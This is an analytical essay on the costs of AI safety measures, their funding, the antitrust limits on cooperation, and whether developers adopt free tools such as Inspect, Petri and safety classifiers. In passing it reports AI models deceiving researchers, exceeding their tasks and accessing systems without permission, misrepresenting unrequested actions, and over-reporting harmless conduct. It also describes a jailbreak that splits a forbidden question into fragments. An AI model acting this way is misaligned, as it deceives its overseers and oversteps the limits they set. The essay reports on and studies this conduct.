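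The 20% is relative to the compute used for the monitored work, not OpenAI's whole compute budget. If that work made up a quarter of a developer's compute, monitoring would add 5% overall. Constantin reports that OpenAI told its customers it wouldn't bill them for the monitoring, so the company pays for it.

Monitoring agents now costs about as much, proportionally, as filtering chats did in 2025, and the cost may well fall in the same way. But more capable models create new risks, and the first measures against a new risk tend to be clumsy and expensive. Leading developers may therefore continue to face a substantial alignment tax even as each measure gets cheaper. A developer a year or two behind could adopt the cheaper version from the start, if someone publishes it.

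### Saving expensive checks for the riskiest actions

A related proposal is to accept that very good safety measures are expensive and use them only where a mistake could be catastrophic. If a share $p$ of actions needs a measure that makes each one $m$ times as expensive, the extra cost is

$$\text{tax} = p(m-1)$$

By the same rule, writing four answers on a tenth of tasks ($p=0.1$, $m=4$) gives a tax of $0.1 \times 3$, or 30%. If 0.1% of actions need 100 times the usual compute, the tax is $0.001 \times 99$, or about 10%.

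A budget a hundred times larger could pay for several independent models to review every step, or for a slow AI system that its developer had designed to be transparent and had vetted unusually thoroughly. Such a system might handle the training and release of new AI models, or a change to a large company's main database, while ordinary agents did everything else. Companies already do this with money, giving a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account and requiring everyone else to send a request.

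The weak point is knowing beforehand which actions are dangerous. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a screening system catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 1.1% of all actions, and about 92% of those flags are false alarms. The tax rises from 10% to about 108%. It would stay near 10% only if the system flagged no more than about one harmless action in 10,000.

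Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, but the full system refuses only 0.05%, so about 110 exchanges are flagged for every refusal. This is practical because the second check takes fairly little compute. If it took a hundred times as much as running the model, the alignment tax would be about 545%. A less sensitive probe would flag fewer exchanges but miss more attacks.

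Missed actions also limit how much safety the expensive measure can provide. If the screening misses 10% of the risk, that 10% remains even when the expensive measure is perfect. A dangerous task is easier to miss when it is split into harmless-looking pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter fragments of a forbidden question through a large body of code and have the model reassemble it.

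Something like this may have gone wrong at OpenAI. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, whereas OpenAI says that before the break-in it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their largest reinforcement learning runs, because it considered these the riskiest.

A more promising version of the proposal, which relies less on recognising danger, is for a developer to give only a few heavily vetted agents the passwords and permissions needed to do anything catastrophic. Safety then depends on whether the other agents can get around the restrictions, which is a security problem.

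### Expert testing and security

Human experts find weaknesses that automated tests miss. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final filter. At an assumed $150 an hour, that work would cost about $260,000, which is a lot for a small company but very little for a large one.

A developer that tries to save money by testing its filter only through a bounty programme, which pays people for breaking the system, may overestimate how strong the filter is. When Anthropic tested the version with a filter that uses little compute in front, participants in its bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Expert attackers outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

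The cost of protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy, is harder to find. RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. No developer could reach the highest level at the time. OpenAI's recent changes give a rough idea of the effort involved. The company isolated risky work from the internet and its other networks, removed shared services that an attacker could exploit, and reduced the number of permanent access rights. It was mainly trying to contain its own models, but the same restrictions should also make theft harder. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount.

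Research can't lower the costs of security as easily as it lowered the cost of filters. Every company has its own systems to secure, and tight security slows down employees' daily work. A free guide does little to reduce the work of securing those systems or the delays that follow.

### Adding up the costs

The early history suggests that staff and time are a greater burden on developers than compute. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the two main training steps for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second.) Training GPT-3, the underlying model, had taken 3,640, so teaching it to follow instructions needed less than 2% as much compute.

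In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. Some of that may have been compute for failed attempts, but most of it presumably went to researchers and the people who rated answers. The whole process took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse its code and data. Much of this work also made the product better, so it would be unfair to count the full cost as a tax. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

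For a present-day comparison, a hypothetical developer might spend $100 million on pretraining, $100 million a year on running the model for customers, and $40 million on training and testing agents. It employs 30 safety staff at $1 million each, including overheads. These amounts are invented, but the percentages for compute come from the measurements above.

| Measure | How the cost arises | Cost |
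|---|---|---|
| Alignment pretraining | 1% of pretraining | $1 million |
| Safety post-training | 0.05% of pretraining | $50,000 |
| Multiple-choice evaluations | 0.003% of pretraining | $3,000 |
| Filters | 1% of running the model | $1 million |
| Monitoring agents | 20% of agent training and testing | $8 million |
| Expert testing | 1,736 hours at $150 | $260,000 |
| Safety staff | 30 people | $30 million |

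The total is about $40 million, or 17% of the $240 million spent on compute. Without staff costs, it would be about $10 million, or 4%. The table leaves out security, for which there is no good figure, and delay. If the new model would earn an extra $50 million a month, one month's delay would cost more than everything in the table. Research has done the most to reduce compute costs, which may be the smallest of these costs.

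### What developers actually spend

AI companies publish very little about how much of their staff and compute goes to safety. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

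OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023, not 20% of what it would have later. If the secured compute was 100 units, the team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI's use grew to 200 units a year, the team's share would be 2.5%.

Figures for staff are just as patchy. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told *Fortune* that August that the company's group working on the safety of very advanced AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on whose work counts as safety, since making a model more truthful, for example, is both safety work and product work.

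The more recent public figures mostly describe single programmes. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring in 2026 measures the extra compute for watching certain models at work, so it isn't comparable to the old promise. Nor does it measure the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety research, or to safety overall. We therefore can't say with any confidence whether the leading developers spend 2% or 20% of their budgets on safety, or how much a less careful developer saves by spending nothing.

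### Why fixed costs hit small developers hardest

Leike observed that the cost of developing InstructGPT was mostly independent of the model's size. Safety therefore takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer must spend $5 million to build its safety filters, tests and training data, plus 2% of its budget to run them, and that a free toolkit reduces the $5 million to $1 million.

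| Developer's budget | Safety share without the toolkit | Safety share with the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 3% | 2.2% |
| $20 million | 27% | 7% |

Both developers save $4 million. The large one will hardly notice, but the saving may determine whether the small one has a safety programme. This is the strongest case for shared tools, and it applies to developers that are careless because they are short of money. An indifferent developer that could easily afford $5 million has no more reason to spend $1 million than it had to spend $5 million, unless customers or regulators give it one.

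Delaying a new model by a month costs a small developer less money than it costs a large one, but a start-up may run out of money in that month, whereas a large company can wait.

### Costs that research can't remove

Some costs, such as waiting for results, would remain even if every safety tool were free. Better tools can shorten the wait, as OpenAI showed when it cut its post-training from nine months to three. But a test of how an agent behaves over a week of unsupervised work takes a week, however many copies the developer runs at once. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. Much of the writing could be automated, but training would still have to stop if the evidence wasn't ready.

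Refusing profitable uses also costs a developer revenue. Anthropic has reduced false refusals by building a more accurate filter, but even a perfect filter would turn away a customer who really wanted help with a chemical weapon. There are few such customers, so the lost revenue is probably small. It would be larger for uses that are both common and risky, such as finding security holes in other people's software.

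Safety measures burden a developer most when a model fails its tests. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. It expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back.

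*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers would presumably have paid partly for that persistence, so it added to both the model's value and its risk.

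The decision followed earlier delays. In August, OpenAI had disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. A week before the GPT-6.1 announcement, it again paused training of its most advanced models, after agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. Anthropic had said in August that it saw no need to slow down, so OpenAI was losing time while at least one major competitor kept working.

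Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the decision to shelve the model cost. If the company can correct the model's behaviour and release a later version, it mainly loses the sales a better product would have brought in the meantime, plus what it spent on the shelved version. If it can't, it loses everything the model would have earned.

A training method that produced a well-behaved model in the first place could have saved OpenAI this money. A better test would not have, and might even have found more problems. Research can therefore make cancellations rarer, though each one would still cost money. If a developer has a 10% chance of failing a test, and failure means a delay that costs $50 million, the expected cost of taking the result seriously is $5 million. Better alignment methods that reduced the chance of failure to 2% would lower the expected cost to $1 million.

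Running the test accounts for little of its cost to a developer that would act on the result. If the test costs $10,000 to run, that developer should expect delays to cost another $5 million. A developer that would release the model regardless of the result pays only the $10,000, but the test then protects nobody.

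## Who pays for safety research that anyone can use

Research has made filters cheaper and safety training less damaging, but somebody has to pay for that research. A developer that pays to develop a safety method and then publishes it gives its competitors the result for free.

A published method is a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for the others and nobody can easily stop them from using it. Companies usually supply too little of such goods. Suppose a new training method would cost $20 million to develop and would be worth $8 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $40 million to them together, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $12 million, so each would rather wait for another to do the work. If the method also makes a catastrophe less likely, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't any developer's customers, and the $40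 million leaves that benefit out.

A developer could keep the method secret and try to earn back its $20 million by having a better product, but then the least careful developer would never get the method.

### What companies pay for anyway

Companies still fund plenty of safety research, partly because much of it improves the product. RLHF can make a model better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests. Safety work also protects a company's reputation, which is worth more to a company with more customers. If the method in the example were worth $25 million to the largest developer, that developer would pay the whole cost and the other four would benefit for free.

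Public money does little good if it pays for work that companies would have done anyway. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, therefore advise governments and charities to favour research that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it adds to the product's usefulness. They expect companies to neglect this research because competition pushes developers to spend on whatever gives them an advantage, and because gains in usefulness are easier to measure than reductions in risk. Developers may also capture much of the value of their systems while bearing little of the harm from a disaster, although Guest and colleagues didn't try to measure developers' share of that harm.

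Neglected research should also have more easy discoveries left. The paper's examples include building small models that are misaligned on purpose, so that researchers can study how the problem arises, and detecting when a system starts to behave in an unfamiliar way. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with its examples, so funders can't expect experts to agree on what companies neglect.

This advice creates a problem for anyone who wants to reach indifferent developers, because the research that most needs public money is often the research those developers have the least reason to use. The problem is much smaller for developers that worry about the risk but can't afford the research.

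### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods work differently. If $x_i$ is the contribution of person $i$ and $X$ is the amount that everyone ends up with, the two extreme cases are:

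$$\text{best-shot:}\quad X=\max(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

$$\text{weakest-link:}\quad X=\min(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

The search for a vaccine is roughly best-shot, because one team's success is enough for everybody. If each resident of a low island maintains one stretch of its sea wall, the wall is weakest-link, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot public good, because once one group publishes a good method, worse ones add little. Applying the method is closer to a weakest-link public good, because one dangerous developer can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. A research subsidy can therefore solve the discovery problem completely without increasing adoption.

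In the earlier example of five developers, the combined risk was still about 22% after the careful four adopted a method that halved their risk. If more research improved the method so that it removed 70% of the risk, but the fifth developer still ignored it, the combined risk would fall only to 21%. If the fifth developer adopted the original version instead, the combined risk would fall to 12%.

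Neither research nor adoption fits its extreme case exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) analyses goods between the extremes, which economists call better-shot and weaker-link. Research is probably better-shot, since nobody knows in advance which approach will work and other groups have to check the one that does. Adoption is weaker-link, because precautions at the careful developers lower the combined risk a little.

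The distinction also affects how much people free-ride, or leave others to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which players contributed in turn. As theory predicted, free-riding was worst for best-shot goods and mildest for weakest-link ones. A player in a best-shot game has little reason to contribute once someone else has, whereas a player who holds back in a weakest-link game reduces what everyone gets, themselves included.

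The best-shot result supports subsidies for discovery, because developers are strongly tempted to wait for each other. The weakest-link result is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes every player wants the public good, and an indifferent developer doesn't count a lower risk to other people as a gain.

### Who pays now

Governments, companies and charities all pay for shared safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a fund of £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about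 £450,000 per project. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications, so the fund turned down over 90% of them.

The government promised a second round for that summer. However, the UK AI Security Institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 but expects to make other academic grants, according to its page *The Alignment Project*.

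The main joint fund run by developers is smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. In October 2023 they and several charities set up a fund of more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. One pays for monitors that try to detect scheming by AI agents. Even if the four companies had provided the whole $10 million, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each over more than two years.

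Some developers also pay outside researchers directly. Anthropic's fellowship programme, for example, gives fellows money, mentors and compute, and they usually publish their work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

Most of the money for independent work seems to come from philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin* collects estimates for 11 funders, and these are the five that expect to give most in 2026:

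| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| All 11 funders | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

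These totals are rough. Some 2026 figures are extrapolated from half a year, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. The totals also define AI safety broadly. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, includes biosecurity and AI's effect on young people in the same programme as model safety. So the amount spent on methods a developer could use must be well below $1.8 billion, though nobody seems to have worked out how far below. It has still grown very much since 2019, when donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

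Spending on AI capabilities is far larger. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly data centres and the computers in them. That is about 165 times what the 11 funders gave that year. The comparison is loose, because those data centres also run Google's search engine and cloud services, and because the philanthropic total leaves out what developers spend on safety in-house. But only a very large correction would make the two sums similar.

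Much of the philanthropic money also depends on AI companies doing well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only part of this would go to AI safety. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited a 10% estimate for the chance of this but would have guessed higher.

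A crash might do less damage than it seems, because AI progress would probably slow and the lost money would matter less. But that depends on which developers slow down, since a government-backed one might keep going after the charities had run short of money.

### Ways to pay for more

Most of this money goes out as grants, which pay researchers before they have found anything. The funder judges a proposal and the people behind it, so grants suit early research, when nobody can say exactly what success would look like. But Guest and colleagues warn that researchers who mainly want to make AI more capable can describe their work as safety, especially if a programme has a lot of money and a vague scope. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations to move money faster, which presumably leaves less time to notice such proposals. A grant for discovering a method also usually ends with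 a paper, whether or not any developer uses the method.

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but it does have to specify a test of success beforehand. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it really knows. It paid out $274,000 for partial ideas rather than a full solution. A sponsor could set a clearer test by planting backdoors in models, as Canale did, and paying whoever finds them. But a method that finds planted flaws may miss natural ones, and nobody can set a test for a flaw they haven't thought of. Prizes also favour researchers who can afford to work unpaid until they win.

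With an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a set standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion toward pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies were already close to having suitable vaccines, so the promise did more for manufacturing than for discovery.

A similar promise for AI could pay for adoption. A funder might offer $1 million each to up to 30 small developers that install a filter meeting some standard. The payment could give even an indifferent developer a selfish reason to install the filter. The funder would have to check whether the filter works and whether the developer leaves it on. An indifferent developer would do only the minimum required for payment, and if the standard were two years old, attackers might already know how to beat every filter that met it.

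Tax credits leave the choice of research to the company. If a government refunds a share $s$ of the cost $c$ of a project, and the project is worth $b$ to the company, the company goes ahead when

$$b > (1-s)c$$

The training method that costs $20 million and is worth $8 million to its developer would need a credit of more than 60%. $b$ is zero for an indifferent developer if the measure doesn't improve its product, so no credit below 100% is enough. The tax authority would have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have an incentive to claim product work as well. RLHF would be hard to classify because it is both. A young company with no profits owes no tax, so a credit doesn't help it unless the government pays it out in cash. A credit also doesn't produce a public good unless the company has to publish its research.

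Donated compute helps researchers who have few chips. The Alignment Project offered £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for each project on the safety of open-weight models, according to the company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The full $50,000 would pay for roughly one of Tice and colleagues' training runs.

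Compute is easy to measure, but the amount used doesn't show what it was used for, since the same chips can make a model safer or more capable. Economists have modelled how subsidising chips might affect a race between developers. Compute credits also don't cover salaries, which are probably the bigger obstacle for a small team.

### What competitors may do together

The five developers could also share the cost. If each paid $4 million for a method worth $8 million to it, all would gain. But antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on.

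American antitrust law is fairly favorable to joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts have to weigh the benefits of a joint research project against any harm to competition. If companies notify the government of the project and later lose an antitrust lawsuit over it, they pay only for the actual damage instead of three times that amount. Agreements to slow down or limit a product are legally much riskier.

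That difference became important in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development together. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI then disclosed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

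On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made such an agreement without an antitrust exemption. They don't object to companies asking Congress for an exemption or for regulation.

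The antitrust case over the AI slowdown pact relies almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes the plaintiffs' description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept this, a cautious company may conclude that it is safer not to request a waiver.

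Washington has shown little interest in a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) similarly call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

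The companies may not need an antitrust waiver for most safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer who advises on such cases, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Most of the experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan before acting on it. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another accepted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation, but preferred not to change the law.

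Researchers can publish a safety method without making an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law is only a small obstacle to discovering such methods, but it matters more for their adoption. The leading developers could promise each other not to release a model until it had passed a certain test, but that would be much closer to what the plaintiffs call illegal, and the least careful developer might not sign.

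## Who uses the free safety tools

Developers can already download many safety tools for free, including evaluations and filters. If a low price were enough to get careless developers to adopt safety measures, we would expect some of them to be using these tools by now.

Whether a developer "uses" a tool depends on how far it goes. There are roughly four degrees of adoption:

| Degree | What the developer does | What would show it |
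|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | Installs the tool | Download counts |
| Run | Tests or filters a real model with it | Logs, or staff describing their work |
| Reported | Publishes the result | A model card, the document that many developers publish with a new model |
| Changes a decision | Retrains, restricts, delays or cancels a model because of the result | An account of the result and of what the developer did about it |

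Only a changed decision is effective adoption, because a test protects nobody if the developer ignores the result.

When a developer's models pass a safety test, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer takes the test seriously or ignores it, because a good result doesn't call for any change. The difference shows only after a bad result, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests.

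### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Inspect handles the routine parts of testing so researchers can concentrate on the test itself. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, each evaluation has three parts. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers. The solver determines how the model tackles a question, for example by reasoning step by step and then criticising its own answer. The scorer marks the result, sometimes using a second model.

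The institute's introductory example tests whether a model understands that people can have false beliefs. Each question is a short story in which someone moves an object, such as a sweater, after another person has left the room. A researcher can run the same test on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI by changing one setting, or run it on an open-weight model. Inspect can also run AI agents in a sandbox during longer tasks.

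UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect and that a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. It also announces a free guide to the rest of the institute's testing infrastructure.

Inspect's most impressive number is its download count. The *inspect-ai* page on pepy.tech, which tracks downloads of Python software, shows about 115.5 million in total and 3.7 million in a recent 30-day period. But these figures include automated downloads, because programmers often set up systems that reinstall all the software their code depends on whenever they change it. Suppose ten programmers each make 20 changes a day, and each change starts five automatic tests that each install Inspect. That team would produce 1,000 downloads per working day, or about 21,000 a month, so fewer than 200 such teams could account for all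 3.7 million.

The most downloaded release of Inspect over a recent quarter was version 0.3.207, with 1.5 million downloads, although version 0.3.259 was already available. People installing a program for the first time normally get the newest version, so many of these downloads probably came from machines set to install an old one rather than from new users. The count can also miss users, since a company that keeps its own copy may download Inspect once for hundreds of employees.

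Organisations' own accounts of their work are better evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* shows that switching had drawbacks even though the tool was free. Apollo thought it might need weeks to move its existing tests, and it would have less control over the design and wait longer for new features. It switched partly because it expected Inspect to add features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken Apollo months to build. Inspect's developers also often answered its complex questions within hours.

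METR, another independent evaluator, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, and UK AISI reports that other governments use it too.

It makes sense that evaluators would adopt Inspect first. Apollo was already maintaining a framework, so a free one saved it work. Inspect also makes testing easier for a developer that runs no safety tests, but using it would still add to that developer's work.

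### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates much of the work of looking for bad behaviour in AI models. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent finding evidence of fraud in its employer's files. An auditor model then acts out the situation with the model being tested, playing the user, inventing tools and making up what those tools return. If the tested model refuses or responds with suspicion, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy and other problems, and picks out the worst ones for people to read. Anthropic estimates that testing one idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

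In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 situations. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Academic researchers have also adapted it. For instance, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses an adapted version to test whether an auditor attacks a model more effectively after reading the model's description of itself. The description helped only slightly.

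The UK AI Security Institute is the best-documented outside user. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants. They found that Petri's situations were often unrealistic. The auditor gave the target suspiciously convenient tools, and some of the tools' outputs were obviously fake. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the researchers studied how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, communicates with the company's servers and built an imitation of Claude Code on top of Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions and picked the original Petri's as more test-like 74% of the time.

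They found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts, but all the ones that people checked were false alarms. One of the four models was an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, so a bad result could have reached Anthropic before the launch. Because the result was reassuring, it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done about a bad one.

Other work by the institute has led developers to make changes. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, describes biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic that revealed dozens of weaknesses. It reports that the institute's work with developers led to fixes, but doesn't attribute them to Inspect or Petri. The developers had also invited a government body to attack their models, which a careless developer is less likely to do.

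A developer might be reluctant to use a competitor's test, especially if the competitor does well on it. In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes the rest of the industry will see the results as neutral and credible now that Petri is independent. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, and the UK institute's red team (staff who attack models to find weaknesses) now helps develop Petri, according to documentation quoted in *automated alignment evaluations have a place when used*.

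The new version also includes Bloom, another free tool from Anthropic. Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour at once, whereas Bloom examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

### Free classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Unlike Anthropic's probes, a separate classifier works with any chatbot. Meta released the first version of Llama Guard in December 2023. In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages and dialects. A month later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which lets developers write their own policy and change it without retraining the classifier.

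A classifier is effectively adopted when it blocks real requests in a real product, and there is little public evidence about who uses one this way. Download counts are again ambiguous, because researchers also use classifiers to grade test answers and clean training data. An outsider can see that a chatbot refused a request, but not whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, or which filter it was. xAI, for example, describes filters for biological and chemical weapons without naming the model behind them.

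Alibaba's release of Qwen3Guard shows that free safety tools don't come only from Western companies. Alibaba has probably used the tool itself, but we can't tell from the release alone whether its own products depend on it.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop free models and tools for securing AI agents and other software. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* argues that safety depends on an agent's permissions, guardrails and logs as well as on the model. The alliance has also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a confidential system for reporting incidents and near misses so that repeated failures lead to shared protections. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says the proposal is open for comment, and gives no figures for how many people use the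 alliance's tools.

The founding members listed in w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) are mostly cloud, security and business software companies, such as Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Salesforce. They have good commercial reasons to secure the agents they sell or use, but few of them train the most powerful models, and none is a Chinese developer.

Membership is also weak evidence of adoption because the alliance has a political purpose. It launched a few days after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A company could join to support that position without installing any of the tools.

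### xAI

Most documented users so far are evaluators, governments, academics and Anthropic, all of which already cared about testing. The main exception is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published the next month, reports that the company used Inspect to run 40 hacking challenges and that Grok 4 solved 43% of them. xAI judged that its existing refusal policy was enough protection, so the test didn't lead to a new safeguard against hacking.

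In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* reported Petri results for several companies' models. Grok 4 took actions that nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them to users more often than any other model tested.

Three months later, xAI audited Grok 4.20 with an internal tool that it had built from Petri. These are some of the results in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), as the share of test situations in which each model behaved badly:

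| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with misuse in a chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helps with misuse as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Helps with misuse when its standing instructions encourage it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Works against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Works against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |

xAI, a less careful developer, did use a free tool, and it published a bad result along with the good ones. The 32% is twice the figure for Grok 4. xAI describes the increase as a side effect of better instruction-following, and released the model anyway. The improvements elsewhere could mean that xAI used the audit to guide its training, which does penalise harmful tendencies. But the company doesn't credit the audit with any change, so the public evidence shows only that xAI ran the audit and reported the results.

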